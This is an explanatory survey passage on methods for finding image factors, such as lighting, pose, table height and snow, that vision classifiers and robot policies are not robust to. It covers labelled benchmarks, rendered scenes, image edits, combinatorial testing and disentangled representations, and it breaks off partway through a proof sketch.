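# Finding the image factors that a vision model is not robust to

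## What it means to find a factor a model is not robust to

A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a judgement about it, such as which object it shows or whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. Engineers train the model on images labelled with the right answer, then measure its accuracy, the share of new images on which its answer matches the label. Because accuracy is an average, it can stay high while the model does badly on a minority of images, such as those with poor light or an odd camera angle. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) defines robustness to such changes as a network's ability to maintain its performance when the distribution of its input data changes, and gives the example of a network trained on clean, sunny images that may perform poorly in rain. Rain is an easy condition to think of, but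 it is harder to automatically find the conditions that nobody thought of and show that they cause the failures.

A factor of variation is any property of the scene or the photograph that can change from image to image, such as pose, lighting, weather or background. The term comes from representation learning, the study of how a network can recode raw data into a more useful form. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) hypothesised that some representations work better than others because they entangle the underlying "explanatory factors of variation" less. Their example was an image produced jointly by light sources, object shapes and surface materials, in which one object's shadow can fall on another and look like an edge that does not exist. Because factors combine in this way, no pixel depends on one factor alone, and a single factor can affect many parts of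 an image. Snow, for example, changes the road, the contrast and the outline of a road sign all at once. They also remarked that it is often hard to determine beforehand which factors will matter for a task, and this is still the main difficulty.

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. If a model performs poorly for some value of a factor, this does little harm while that value is rare, but a distribution shift can make it common.

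A slice is a subset of images that share a property, and an error slice is one on which the model does markedly worse than on average. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) cites a medical example in which leading skin-lesion models did noticeably worse on darker skin, and their training data had too few examples of it. Detectors have error slices too, and *GH-ESD* (2025) provides a collection of error slices that experts annotated from the real failures of several object detectors and a segmentation model.

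Most images don't come with labels for weather, lighting or pose, so error slices usually can't be found just by sorting images by these factors. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) points out that such metadata is often unavailable in medical imaging, and that an audit by predefined subgroups misses errors outside them. Slice discovery methods try to find error slices without this metadata, and they usually need embeddings to do so. An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image or a text. Images with similar content tend to get similar lists, so a program can group snowy photographs together even if nobody has labelled them as snowy. However, a single number in the list seldom corresponds to a single factor, and trying to make it do so is called disentanglement.

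### A detector in the snow

Suppose a model that decides whether a photograph contains a stop sign is right on 95% of 10,000 test images. Snow appears in 300 of those images, and the model is right on only 60% of them. The performance gap, accuracy on all images minus accuracy on the snowy slice, is 35 percentage points. The model makes 500 mistakes, 120 of them on snowy images, so 3% of the images account for 24% of the errors. On the other 9,700 images it makes 380 mistakes, an accuracy of 96.1%.

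Now someone installs the detector where 30% of images have snow. If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy becomes 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 96.1%, or about 85.3%. The model has lost almost ten points without changing at all, and nothing in the original 95% gave any warning. (With only 300 snowy images the 60% is itself uncertain by five or six points either way, but that moves the forecast by less than two.)

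Conventions for measuring the gap differ a little. Liu and colleagues compare the error rate on images of a class that have the attribute with the rate on images of the same class that lack it. *Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation* (Paul and Burlina, 2022) subtracts the lowest accuracy over all values of a factor from the highest. For snow against no snow, this gives 36 points instead of 35, a negligible difference. The choice of convention matters more for common properties. When a slice makes up half the data, its failures also lower the overall average, so the gap against that average is only half the gap against the other images.

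### Seeing snow and adding snow

None of these gaps shows that snow is to blame. To state what blame would mean, write the image as

x = g(z1, ..., zd, noise)

where z1 to zd are the factors, g is the whole process that turns a scene and a camera into pixels, and the noise stands for everything left over. The image has a label y. A loss scores the model's answer against y, and the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the expected loss is just the error rate. The effect of factor i at value v is then

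E[loss | do(zi = v)] − E[loss]

The second term is the average loss on images as they normally occur. In the first term, do() is the standard causal inference notation for an intervention, which sets factor i to the value v and leaves the processes that set the other factors unchanged. For example, adding snow to a scene may brighten it, and the extra brightness counts as part of the snow's effect, but the time of day stays the same. A positive result means that setting the factor to v increases the model's average loss.

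In the same notation, the performance gap is E[loss | zi = v] − E[loss], without the do(). Conditioning on snow selects the images that happened to have it, along with whatever else tended to occur with it. Suppose most of the 300 snowy photographs were taken at dusk, and the detector fails in dim light whatever the weather. The gap is still 35 points, but if snow is added to a representative set of the test photographs, most of them taken in daylight, the error rate stays close to 5%, so the effect of snow is about zero. Dusk is a confounder here, a variable linked to both the suspected factor and the failures. The forecast of 85.3% is then unreliable too, because it assumed that new snowy images would resemble the old ones in every other respect. If the new images come from a town where it snows at noon, performance might not drop.

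*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) introduces the closest published relative of this definition. Its causal concept effect is the classifier's expected output under do(concept present) minus its expected output under do(concept absent). A question about robustness needs the loss instead of the output, because a factor can make a model less confident without making it wrong. The same logic still applies, as the paper's toy experiment shows. A network was trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Flipping only a bar's colour left the prediction unchanged, so the causal effect was zero. But TCAV, an established method that scores how much a concept contributes to a class, gave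 colour a score of 1.0, probably because colour and class were correlated in the data.

It is easy to switch the colour of drawn bars without changing anything else, but nobody can do the same to a street photograph with full confidence. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume they can change one concept and leave all the others the same. This assumption fails when concepts exclude each other, as noon and night do.

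The distinction seems to matter for realistic images of faces. A 2017 measurement found that three commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups, using portraits of members of six national parliaments. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, saw the same pattern when they trained their own classifiers and tested them on a replica of that benchmark. They also noticed that very few of the men in it had long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. So they generated synthetic faces that differed in chosen attributes but otherwise matched as far as possible, and had people rate what each face looked like. In this experiment, the errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but they found no such dependence on skin colour, which had been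 prominent in the observational result.

That result comes from one generator and one task, and the generator had learned from a skewed set of faces. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied the same kind of experiment to three research models for recognising identities and found lower accuracy for Black and East Asian faces, so it would be a mistake to conclude that experiments tend to find no effect of skin colour or race. The two studies do support the view that the observed gap and the causal effect can disagree, and that one cannot tell in advance whether they will.

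### Three ways a factor can shift

A factor that hurts a model becomes a practical problem when its distribution changes, and Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, sorted out how this can happen. They write the joint distribution of factors and images as p(factors) × p(image | factors). A shift, on their account, changes only the first term. The world mixes its factors differently, but any given mixture still produces the same kinds of image. (This is a real assumption. A new camera sensor violates it unless the sensor is itself on the list of factors, though they do allow the list to be extremely large.)

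In low-data drift, a value that was rare in training becomes common in use, so the training probability of zi = v is much smaller than its probability at test time. The detector that goes from 3% snow to 30% is an example if snow was as rare in its training images as in its test images.

A spurious correlation is a link between a factor and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Suppose nearly all the snowy training photographs show roads without a stop sign. A stop sign is then much less likely given snow than overall, and the detector can improve its training accuracy by treating snow as evidence that no sign is there, even though snow and stop signs are unrelated on real roads. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart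 blue. A model meant to learn shape can get a perfect score on that set by learning colour instead.

Unseen data shift occurs when a factor takes a value in use that never occurred in training. Wiles and colleagues also require that training included at least two other values of the factor, since otherwise the model could not have learned that the factor is irrelevant. If snow is the unseen value, a detector trained on clear skies, rain and fog meets this condition, while one trained only on clear skies does not.

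Under their assumption, these cases cover everything that can change for a label and one other factor. Low-data drift and unseen data change how often each value of the factor occurs, and a spurious correlation changes how the label depends on the factor. Real shifts combine these changes.

The distinction affects how to repair a model. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods for improving robustness. Pretraining on a large image collection and augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) both helped in many cases, but the best method differed across datasets and shifts. Knowing that a model fails on snow is therefore not quite enough to choose a repair. It also helps to know whether the model has seen too little snow or has learned something false about it.

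### What a full answer has to contain

Under these definitions, a complete solution must name a factor that a person can understand, measure its causal effect, and give some account of what it missed. An engineer can't tell which photographs to collect from a name like "group 14 of the embeddings". The dusk and hair length examples show why the causal effect must be measured. Konforti and colleagues describe the difficulty of slice discovery as finding coherent groups of errors and then explaining their cause in human concepts, which is close to the first two requirements.

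The failures that a search missed get less attention and are probably the hardest to report. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) says that its method can show that a model has failures but cannot prove that it has none. If such a search finds no failures, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed them.

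People who find such a factor may limit deployment, for example by switching the stop-sign detector off when it snows. They may also collect more images of the kind that fails, or change the training so that the model stops relying on the factor. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, tried the last two on a toy dataset of simple shapes. He planted two faults in the training images: shape was perfectly linked to horizontal position, and all but a few orientations were missing. His audit ran the model on images in which all the factors varied together, then used analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, to estimate how strongly the loss depended on each one. It identified both faults, and extra images aimed at them raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. The same amount of extra data drawn at random from a balanced set raised it slightly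 more, to 82.4%, so the diagnosis explained the failure but didn't lead to the largest gain in accuracy. Few people working outside toy datasets have a balanced set to draw from, however. As Sarkar acknowledges, the audit covers only the factors that the image generator exposes as settings.

Researchers still describe finding the factors without such a list as an unsolved problem. In 2022, Wiles and colleagues called discovering failures of vision classifiers in real-world settings "an open challenge". *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes working out which spurious correlations a vision-language model (one trained on images and text together) has learned as "an ongoing challenge", because nobody knows all of the model's biases beforehand. Researchers presenting a new method have some motive to call a problem open, but the limits of the paper's own tool support the description.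 The tool looks for objects and settings that appear too often or too rarely among the images a model ranks highest for a query. It can only flag things that a captioning program mentions, and in the paper's experiments only things mentioned at least ten times in a dataset.

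## Testing a list of factors written in advance

The simplest way to look for factors that hurt a model is to list the likely ones, get images in which each of them varies, and compare the model's accuracy across their values. The factors are named in advance, so nobody has to work out names for them from the results. The main work is getting images whose factors are known. Researchers have done this by paying people to label existing photographs, building scenes in 3D software, and editing photographs automatically.

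### Labels from people

*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labels all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, for 16 factors. These are pose, background, colour, pattern, texture, shape, style, brighter light, darker light, larger size, smaller size, partial view, blocking by an object, blocking by a person, the presence of other objects, and subcategory (a distinct type or breed within the class, such as a minivan among cars).

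Annotators saw each photograph beside three prototypes of its class, because it is hard to tell what is unusual about a photograph seen alone. The prototypes were the images that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had identified correctly with the most confidence. The annotator ticked every factor on which the photograph differed from the prototypes, described the differences in a short text, and named the main one in a single word. One trained annotator labelled each image, though several people reviewed a subset beforehand to check quality.

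The raw ticks don't separate images very well, since annotators ticked pose for about 80% of them and background for about 71%. The researchers therefore kept one top factor per image, choosing the ticked factor whose embedding was most similar to that of the written description. For each factor they then computed

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

The ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate with and without the factor. In the stop-sign example, the ratio for snow is 40% / 5% = 8. The ratio also equals the factor's share of the mistakes divided by its share of all images, which for snow is 24% / 3% = 8.

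Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and found that texture, subcategory and occlusion were the factors most associated with mistakes, with little difference between architectures or training methods. One vision transformer (a common type of image network) with 84% overall accuracy got about a third of the images with these factors wrong, which is 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall error rate. Its weaknesses also depended on the class. For dogs, mistakes were associated with breed and with other objects in the picture, while unusual poses did little harm.

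Some of these results rest on few images. Texture is the top factor for 283 images and blocking by an object for only 80. With 80 images, an error rate of one third is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and running more models on the same images doesn't reduce that uncertainty much. The researchers also noticed that ImageNet's labels are less accurate on the same factors that models find hard, so some of the apparent weakness may come from labeling mistakes. And because the photographs are unaltered, confounders can distort an error ratio just as they distort the performance gap.

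### Scenes built in a renderer

A renderer can change one factor in an image and keep the others fixed. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a testing tool built on Blender, a 3D graphics program. The user supplies environments and 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise, and chooses which "controls" to vary, such as orientation, zoom, background or surface texture. A search policy picks the settings to render, for example every point on a grid. The tool then runs the classifier on each image and reports its accuracy by object and setting. This comes close to directly measuring a factor's causal effect on accuracy in rendered images.

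The same tool lets a user follow up a suspicion. ResNet-18, a small classifier, did worse on a coffee mug when the inside of the mug was visible. The researchers had noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when there was coffee inside, and adding water moved its answers towards "bucket". (This particular mug was a shaky subject from the start. The classifier recognised it in just 13.4% of easy renderings on a white background, against 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs.)

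A classifier's failures on rendered images might be artefacts of the renderer, so Leclerc and colleagues checked whether they also occurred in photographs. They used 3D models of a real studio and various objects in it. For each object, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, arranged the real object to match each one, and photographed it. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases. Chance would give about 50%, because half of the chosen renderings were failures. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer, whose surfaces are hard to simulate.

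Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) compared factors across eleven pretrained models in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*. They rendered about 7 million images of 2,700 objects from 54 classes, varying position, size, lighting colour, background and pose. Each factor had a canonical value, such as an upright pose. They trained the models on images with canonical values and tested them on new objects, first in the canonical setting and then with one factor changed. They did this both by training only a linear classifier on top of the frozen network and by fine-tuning the whole network.

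| Factor changed | Average loss of accuracy, linear classifier (points) | Average loss of accuracy, fine-tuned network (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The fine-tuned networks averaged 82.7% on new objects in the canonical setting, and varying the pose lowered this to about 33%. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that changes in position and lighting colour do little harm because ordinary augmentation already imitates them by shifting or tinting the image, but turning the object around requires information about its shape.

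On pose, this seems to contradict *ImageNet-X*, where models did comparatively well on images whose main peculiarity was their pose. The word "pose" probably covers different things in the two tests. *ImageNet-X* counts a photograph's pose as unusual if it differs from the pose in three prototypes, and photographers mostly take pictures of things the right way up. In the rendered images, objects turn through poses that the models never saw in training. A list of factors therefore needs to include the range of each one.

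The sizes of these losses are outdated, since all eleven models are from 2022 or earlier. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 13 points over its predecessor, DINOv2, on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with varied viewpoints, backgrounds and poses. A single accuracy for the whole set can't show which of the three factors this large gain came from. Separating the factors requires sets such as *MAPS* (2026), which renders objects from 560 ImageNet classes and controls nine properties of the background, camera and lighting independently.

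### Editing what a robot sees

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict a robot's failures by editing the images from its cameras, because testing a robot in a real workplace is slow and a 3D copy of the workplace can take months to build. The robot's policy, the network that turns camera images into movements, had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. The researchers chose twelve changes: red, green or blue lighting; a red, green or blue table surface; one of four distracting objects; a person standing near the table; and a different table height.

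Their method, RoboART, works as follows.

1. An image generator edits 100 ordinary camera images for each change, following a written instruction. It makes four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. The policy turns each edited image into an embedding. The program measures how far this lies from the nearest embeddings of ordinary training images.
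3. A threshold separates normal distances from abnormal ones. The researchers set it so that the share of ordinary images beyond the threshold equals the robot's ordinary failure rate, about 35%.
4. The predicted success rate for a change is the share of its edited images that stay within the threshold.

The method uses no observed failures. It assumes that a policy's failure rate roughly equals the fraction of its inputs that are unusual for that policy. This may not be true, so the researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on the real robot. For two policies, the predicted and actual success rates differed by 0.10 and 0.19 on average. With about 20 trials per condition, the measured rates are uncertain by up to about 0.2. The predicted and actual rankings of the twelve changes had correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement.

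Changing the table height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while having a person stand by the table made almost no difference. Most people would have guessed the opposite, because the training data already included objects in many positions on the table.

The edits are imperfect. Editing the lighting, for example, leaves the shadows where they were. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how hard it is in general to change one property without adding artefacts that confuse the analysis. The section "Confirming that a factor causes the failure" covers these side effects.

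### Current models, factor by factor

Much of the recent factor-by-factor testing has also been in robotics. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) took LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and varied seven factors: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, lighting, background texture, sensor noise, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. Each factor has finer settings. Lighting, for example, covers the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. According to *DIVA* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it has 10,030 variants, and the official protocol excludes them all from the policy's training data.

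*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six recent models on the visual and physical factors. On average, they succeeded in 58% of the variants that moved the camera and 60% of those that changed the robot, but they handled lighting changes well. *JevVLA* (2026) shows the same pattern in the baseline version of a single policy, with success rates of 65% for changes to the robot's starting position, 73% for camera, 86% for lighting and 89% for background texture. So in 2026, as in 2022, changes in geometry hurt performance more than changes in lighting. Background was the second most harmful factor for the image classifiers but the least harmful for the policy in *JevVLA*.

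Models that do well on the standard tasks can still fail often under perturbation. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), models that succeeded in 79% to 97% of standard runs succeeded in only 40% to 63% of perturbed runs. Two of the models scored 95% and 94% on the standard runs, but under perturbation the second scored almost nine points higher than the first.

### When factors combine

All these scores come from changing one factor at a time, which can miss a failure that occurs only when two factors combine. Leclerc and colleagues found such a failure when they tested a classifier on a rendered orange. The classifier was generally very accurate when the camera zoomed in 2x on the orange, but at that zoom it failed against one sunlit mountain background.

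Testing every combination of factors becomes impractical as the list grows. Sixteen factors that are each either present or absent have 2^16 = 65,536 joint settings, which would require more than 6.5 million images at 100 images per setting. Testing only pairs of factors requires far fewer images. Sixteen factors form 120 pairs, and each pair has four combinations (both present, both absent, or either one alone), for a total of 480 combinations.

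Even 480 settings are more than needed, because each setting fixes all 16 factors and so fills one cell for each of the 120 pairs. Eight settings can fill all 480 cells if each factor is on in the first setting and exactly three others, and no two factors have the same three. Any two factors are then both on in the first setting. Each is also on in some setting where the other is off, because their sets of three differ. Since both are on in the first setting, the settings where either is on number at most seven, which leaves at least one where both are off. There are 35 ways to choose three settings from the other seven, which is enough for 16 factors.

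Mathematicians call a plan like this a covering array. Testing every combination of k factors with v values each takes v^k tests, whereas a covering array only has to include, for each set of t factors (with t less than k), every combination of their values at least once (*Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, 2017). Engineers borrowed the idea from software testing. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures.

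It is unclear whether this holds for vision models. *TestifAI* (2026) states the underlying assumption that most failures involve only a few perturbations, but the 2019 paper suggests that neural networks may be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties. A more practical problem is that camera angle and brightness are continuous, so testers must first choose a finite set of values for each, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. If the model fails only at camera angles between 40 and 50 degrees and the chosen angles are 30 and 60, the array covers every pair of values and still misses the failure.

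Recent benchmarks handle combinations in simpler ways. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) changes six factors one at a time and then all at once, at three levels of severity. This shows whether damage accumulates, but it leaves out the 56 combinations of two to five factors at each level. *SynDORBench* (2026), a rendered test for vision-language models, balances distance, lighting and viewpoint separately, so that each value of a factor is about equally common. This doesn't guarantee that combinations of values are balanced. If most of the dark images are also distant ones, distance is a confounder for lighting.

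Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, searched for the worst combination of image operations rather than trying to cover them all. Their list had ten operations, such as changing the brightness or strengthening the red channel, with 211 choices of operation and strength in total. Applying three in a row gives 211^3, or about 9.4 million, sequences, and applying five gives about 418 billion. The search applies each sequence it tries to a whole set of images and looks for the one that gives the lowest accuracy. It needs only the model's predictions, not its weights.

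They compared random sampling with an evolutionary search, which starts from ten random recipes, favours those that lower the model's accuracy most, swaps parts between them and occasionally replaces an operation at random. On handwritten digits, the worst of 10,000 random recipes lowered the model's accuracy from 99.3% to 16.0%, while the evolutionary search lowered it to 12.2% with about 1,000 evaluations per run. The difference was much larger for a widely used face detector with recipes of five operations. Random search lowered its accuracy from 87.8% to 51.6%, and evolutionary search lowered it to 17.4%, although the evolutionary result varied a lot between sets of faces.

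How much these failures matter depends on whether the altered images still show enough for a model to answer correctly. The search itself does not ensure that they do, so Volpi and Murino relied on choosing mild operations. They observed that the face detector tended to fail when features such as the nose had faded or disappeared. An engineer also still has to find out which of a recipe's five steps caused the failure.

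### Would varied training data do instead?

One could object that this testing is unnecessary. If variety in the training data makes models robust in general, engineers could vary everything they can without learning which factor caused the errors.

There is some evidence that training a model on variation in one factor also makes it more robust to others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this usually happened, and that the effect was strongest between position and lighting colour. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART had predicted to be worst (blue lighting, a blue table surface and the changed table height). Success rates rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under the other lighting and table colours, for which the robot had no new data.

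The transfer has limits, though. In the 3D-object study, when half of the training objects varied in one factor, the average benefit for the other factors was only 1 to 3 points, and pose gained little from variation in anything else. For the robot, the transfer that Majumdar and colleagues measured was to other colours of light and table, which are close relatives of the conditions they trained on. They also compared the robot before and after the new data, not targeted data against the same amount of untargeted data, so the result can't settle whether the search was needed. (In Sarkar's toy experiment, the untargeted data did slightly better.)

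Partial variety can do harm. When Ibrahim and colleagues varied only 5% of the training objects, the loss from changing an object's position grew from about 5 points to nearly 40. When they varied a factor for half of the classes, models lost an average of 50 points on the remaining classes, more than double the loss with no variation. The loss was smaller only for classes very similar to the varied ones. The variation had probably become a spurious correlation. If only chairs and lamps appear upside down in training, being upside down is evidence for a chair or a lamp. Idrissi and colleagues saw a milder side effect with augmentation. Randomly altering the colours of training images made a network more robust to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose.

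Volpi and Murino made the most direct comparison by training some models with random recipes from their list and others with the recipes that their search had found most harmful. On the digits, random recipes raised the worst accuracy that evolutionary search could find from 12.2% to 92.7%, and searched recipes raised it to 97.7%. On small colour photographs, the corresponding figures were 56.5%, 86.2% and 91.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from variety alone, which supports the objection. But the random recipes came from the same written list as the test. Augmentations have to vary particular factors, so whoever chooses them has already made a list of factors, perhaps without thinking of it as one.

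### What nobody wrote down

This kind of test can't reveal a factor that isn't on its list. Idrissi and colleagues checked their list for gaps and found that the annotators' 20 most common one-word summaries all fell under its 16 factors. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the annotators wrote the summaries on the same form as the 16 tick boxes, which may have influenced their choice of words. A cause of failure that affects one image in a thousand would also be unlikely to reach the top 20.

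A list written in advance can leave out a factor that matters. Table height nearly disabled one of Majumdar and colleagues' policies, but it isn't one of the seven factors in *LIBERO-Plus*, so testing a policy on all 10,030 variants doesn't show how it handles a lower table. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) includes table height among eleven properties of the robot's hardware setup. It also includes faults that leave every camera image unchanged, such as a calibration error that rotates the robot's movements by 2 to 25 degrees. No list of visual factors would contain this error, and RoboART could not predict its effect, since it needs a change that shows up in the image. Leclerc and colleagues tested the coffee in the mug only because they had looked at a map of the classifier's errors and wondered about the mug's contents.

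## Learning the factors from unlabelled images

A written list of factors leaves out any that its writers did not think of, but those factors may still vary across a large collection of photographs. One approach from representation learning is to train a network on the unlabelled images until it can compress each one into a code, a short list of numbers, and redraw the image from that code. In a disentangled code, each number, or coordinate, tracks only one factor. For a stop-sign detector, one coordinate might track the size of the sign and another the brightness of the photograph. An engineer could then change one coordinate at a time, redraw the images and count how often the detector fails. If changing a coordinate raises the error rate, the factor it tracks may be one the detector is not robust to, and the redrawn images show what the coordinate changes.

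The plan is appealing because it needs no list of factors and no labels for them, and because changing one coordinate while holding the others fixed resembles an intervention. But it works only if each coordinate corresponds to one factor.

### An autoencoder with an independence penalty

Most attempts to learn such a code use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which joins two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate instead of an exact value, and training draws z at random from that range. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the images:

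E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) || p(z))

The term with log p(x | z) is higher when the decoder redraws the image accurately. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the encoder's output distribution, q(z | x), differs from a fixed distribution, p(z), which is usually a set of independent standard normals (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1).

Nothing in this formula ties each coordinate to one factor, so researchers have added penalties that push the coordinates towards independence. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compare six methods of this kind. The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number above 1. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE subtract a separate penalty,

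γ KL(q(z) || q(z1) × q(z2) × ... × q(zd))

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole collection and γ sets the strength. This penalty, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the coordinates are statistically independent. The reasoning is that if the factors vary independently in the world, a code with independent coordinates should line up with them.

### A trial on traffic signs

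Paul and Burlina tried the whole plan with a different kind of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their version, InfoStyleGAN, gives the generator a class label, random noise and ten numbers that serve as the code. An auxiliary network estimates the ten numbers from each generated image, and training adjusts the generator to make these estimates more accurate. Each number therefore has to change the image in a recognisable way.

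The researchers trained this generator and a ResNet-50 classifier on the same photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. They then generated about 101,000 signs, with each coordinate spread evenly between −2 and 2. For each coordinate, they sorted the images into ten groups by its value and took the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. Three coordinates stood out, with gaps of 22.9, 18.5 and 13.5 points, while the other seven had gaps between 0.7 and 1.3. (With about 10,000 images in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly one point, so those seven show no clear effect.)

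The researchers judged from the redrawn images that the coordinate with the largest gap controlled the size of the sign and that the one with an 18.5-point gap controlled the lighting. The coordinate with a 13.5-point gap seemed to control much the same thing as the lighting coordinate, which should not happen in a disentangled code. On celebrity photographs, where the classifier predicted age, the largest gaps were 8.8 points for a coordinate that seemed to control lighting and 7.2 points for one that seemed to control skin colour. The method produced these sensible candidates without a list of factors to test, although most engineers would have listed lighting and sign size anyway.

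The effects looked much smaller in real photographs. In an earlier version of the study, *Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations*, Paul and Burlina (2021) also measured sign area and brightness in the real test images and found gaps of only 3.3 and 2.1 points. The generator probably accounts for part of the difference. The classifier was right on 98.5% of real test photographs but only about 82% of generated ones, even when the coordinate under study had no effect, so the generated signs must differ from real ones in other ways that confuse the classifier.

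Repairs based on the code had mixed results too. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) had already used a GAN's code to vary factors such as make-up and skin tone in images of faces, and trained models to ignore the changes. When Paul and Burlina added generated signs that varied the lighting coordinate, the gap on generated images fell from 18.5 points to 2.8, but the gap on real photographs grew from 2.1 to 3.3. Their two other repairs for lighting also widened the real gap. They then used photographs of known brightness to select a repair, and the one they selected varied a coordinate that had looked harmless. Differences of about a point may be chance, but these results don't suggest that the lighting coordinate was the right one to repair.

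The researchers warn against calling a classifier fair based on generated images alone. They also point out that a GAN may capture only some of the important factors, and that theirs captured global factors, which affect the whole image, but not local ones, which affect a single car or pedestrian. The test is also limited because the generator and the classifier learned from the same photographs. If none of those showed snow, the generator could not generate it, and the test could not reveal that snow confuses the classifier.

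### Two codes for the same images

A better generator would help with badly drawn signs, but its coordinates might still not match the factors, as a case with two factors shows.

Let s be the size of the sign and b the brightness of the photograph, and suppose they are independent standard normals. Now define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var(s) − Var(b))/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v are independent standard normals too. If we plot each photograph as a point on a chart of size against brightness, the points form a round cloud. u and v are another pair of perpendicular axes through this cloud, at 45 degrees to the size and brightness axes.

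No information is lost, because s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. A decoder that receives u and v can compute s and b and then produce the same image as a decoder for s and b. Both codes generate the same images with the same probabilities, and both have a total correlation of zero, so collecting more unlabelled photographs can't show which is right.

This matters for finding the factor that breaks a model. Suppose the detector fails whenever b is below −1.5, whatever the size of the sign, giving an overall error rate of 6.7%. The table shows what an engineer would measure by fixing one coordinate two standard deviations from its mean and letting the other vary.

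| Code | Setting | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size and brightness | s = −2 | 6.7% |
| Size and brightness | b = −2 | 100% |
| Mixed code | u = −2 | 45% |
| Mixed code | v = 2 | 45% |

With the mixed code, a detector that is sensitive only to brightness appears equally sensitive to both coordinates. Images with low u mostly show small, dark signs and those with high v mostly show large, dark ones, so an engineer who compared them carefully might notice that both sets are dark. The darkness is harder to notice when more factors are mixed. If brightness were spread evenly over ten coordinates, moving one coordinate two standard deviations in the darker direction would raise the error rate only to 18%, and nine other factors could be changing at the same time.

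### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The example generalises beyond normal distributions, which are unusually easy to rotate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for any two or more independent factors whose distributions have a density (Theorem 1). The proof scrambles the factors as follows.

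1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard normal.
3. Multiply the resulting list by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so the results are still independent standard normals, but each of them now depends on every factor.
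4. Undo the conversions of steps 2 and 1, so that each coordinate gets its original distribution back.

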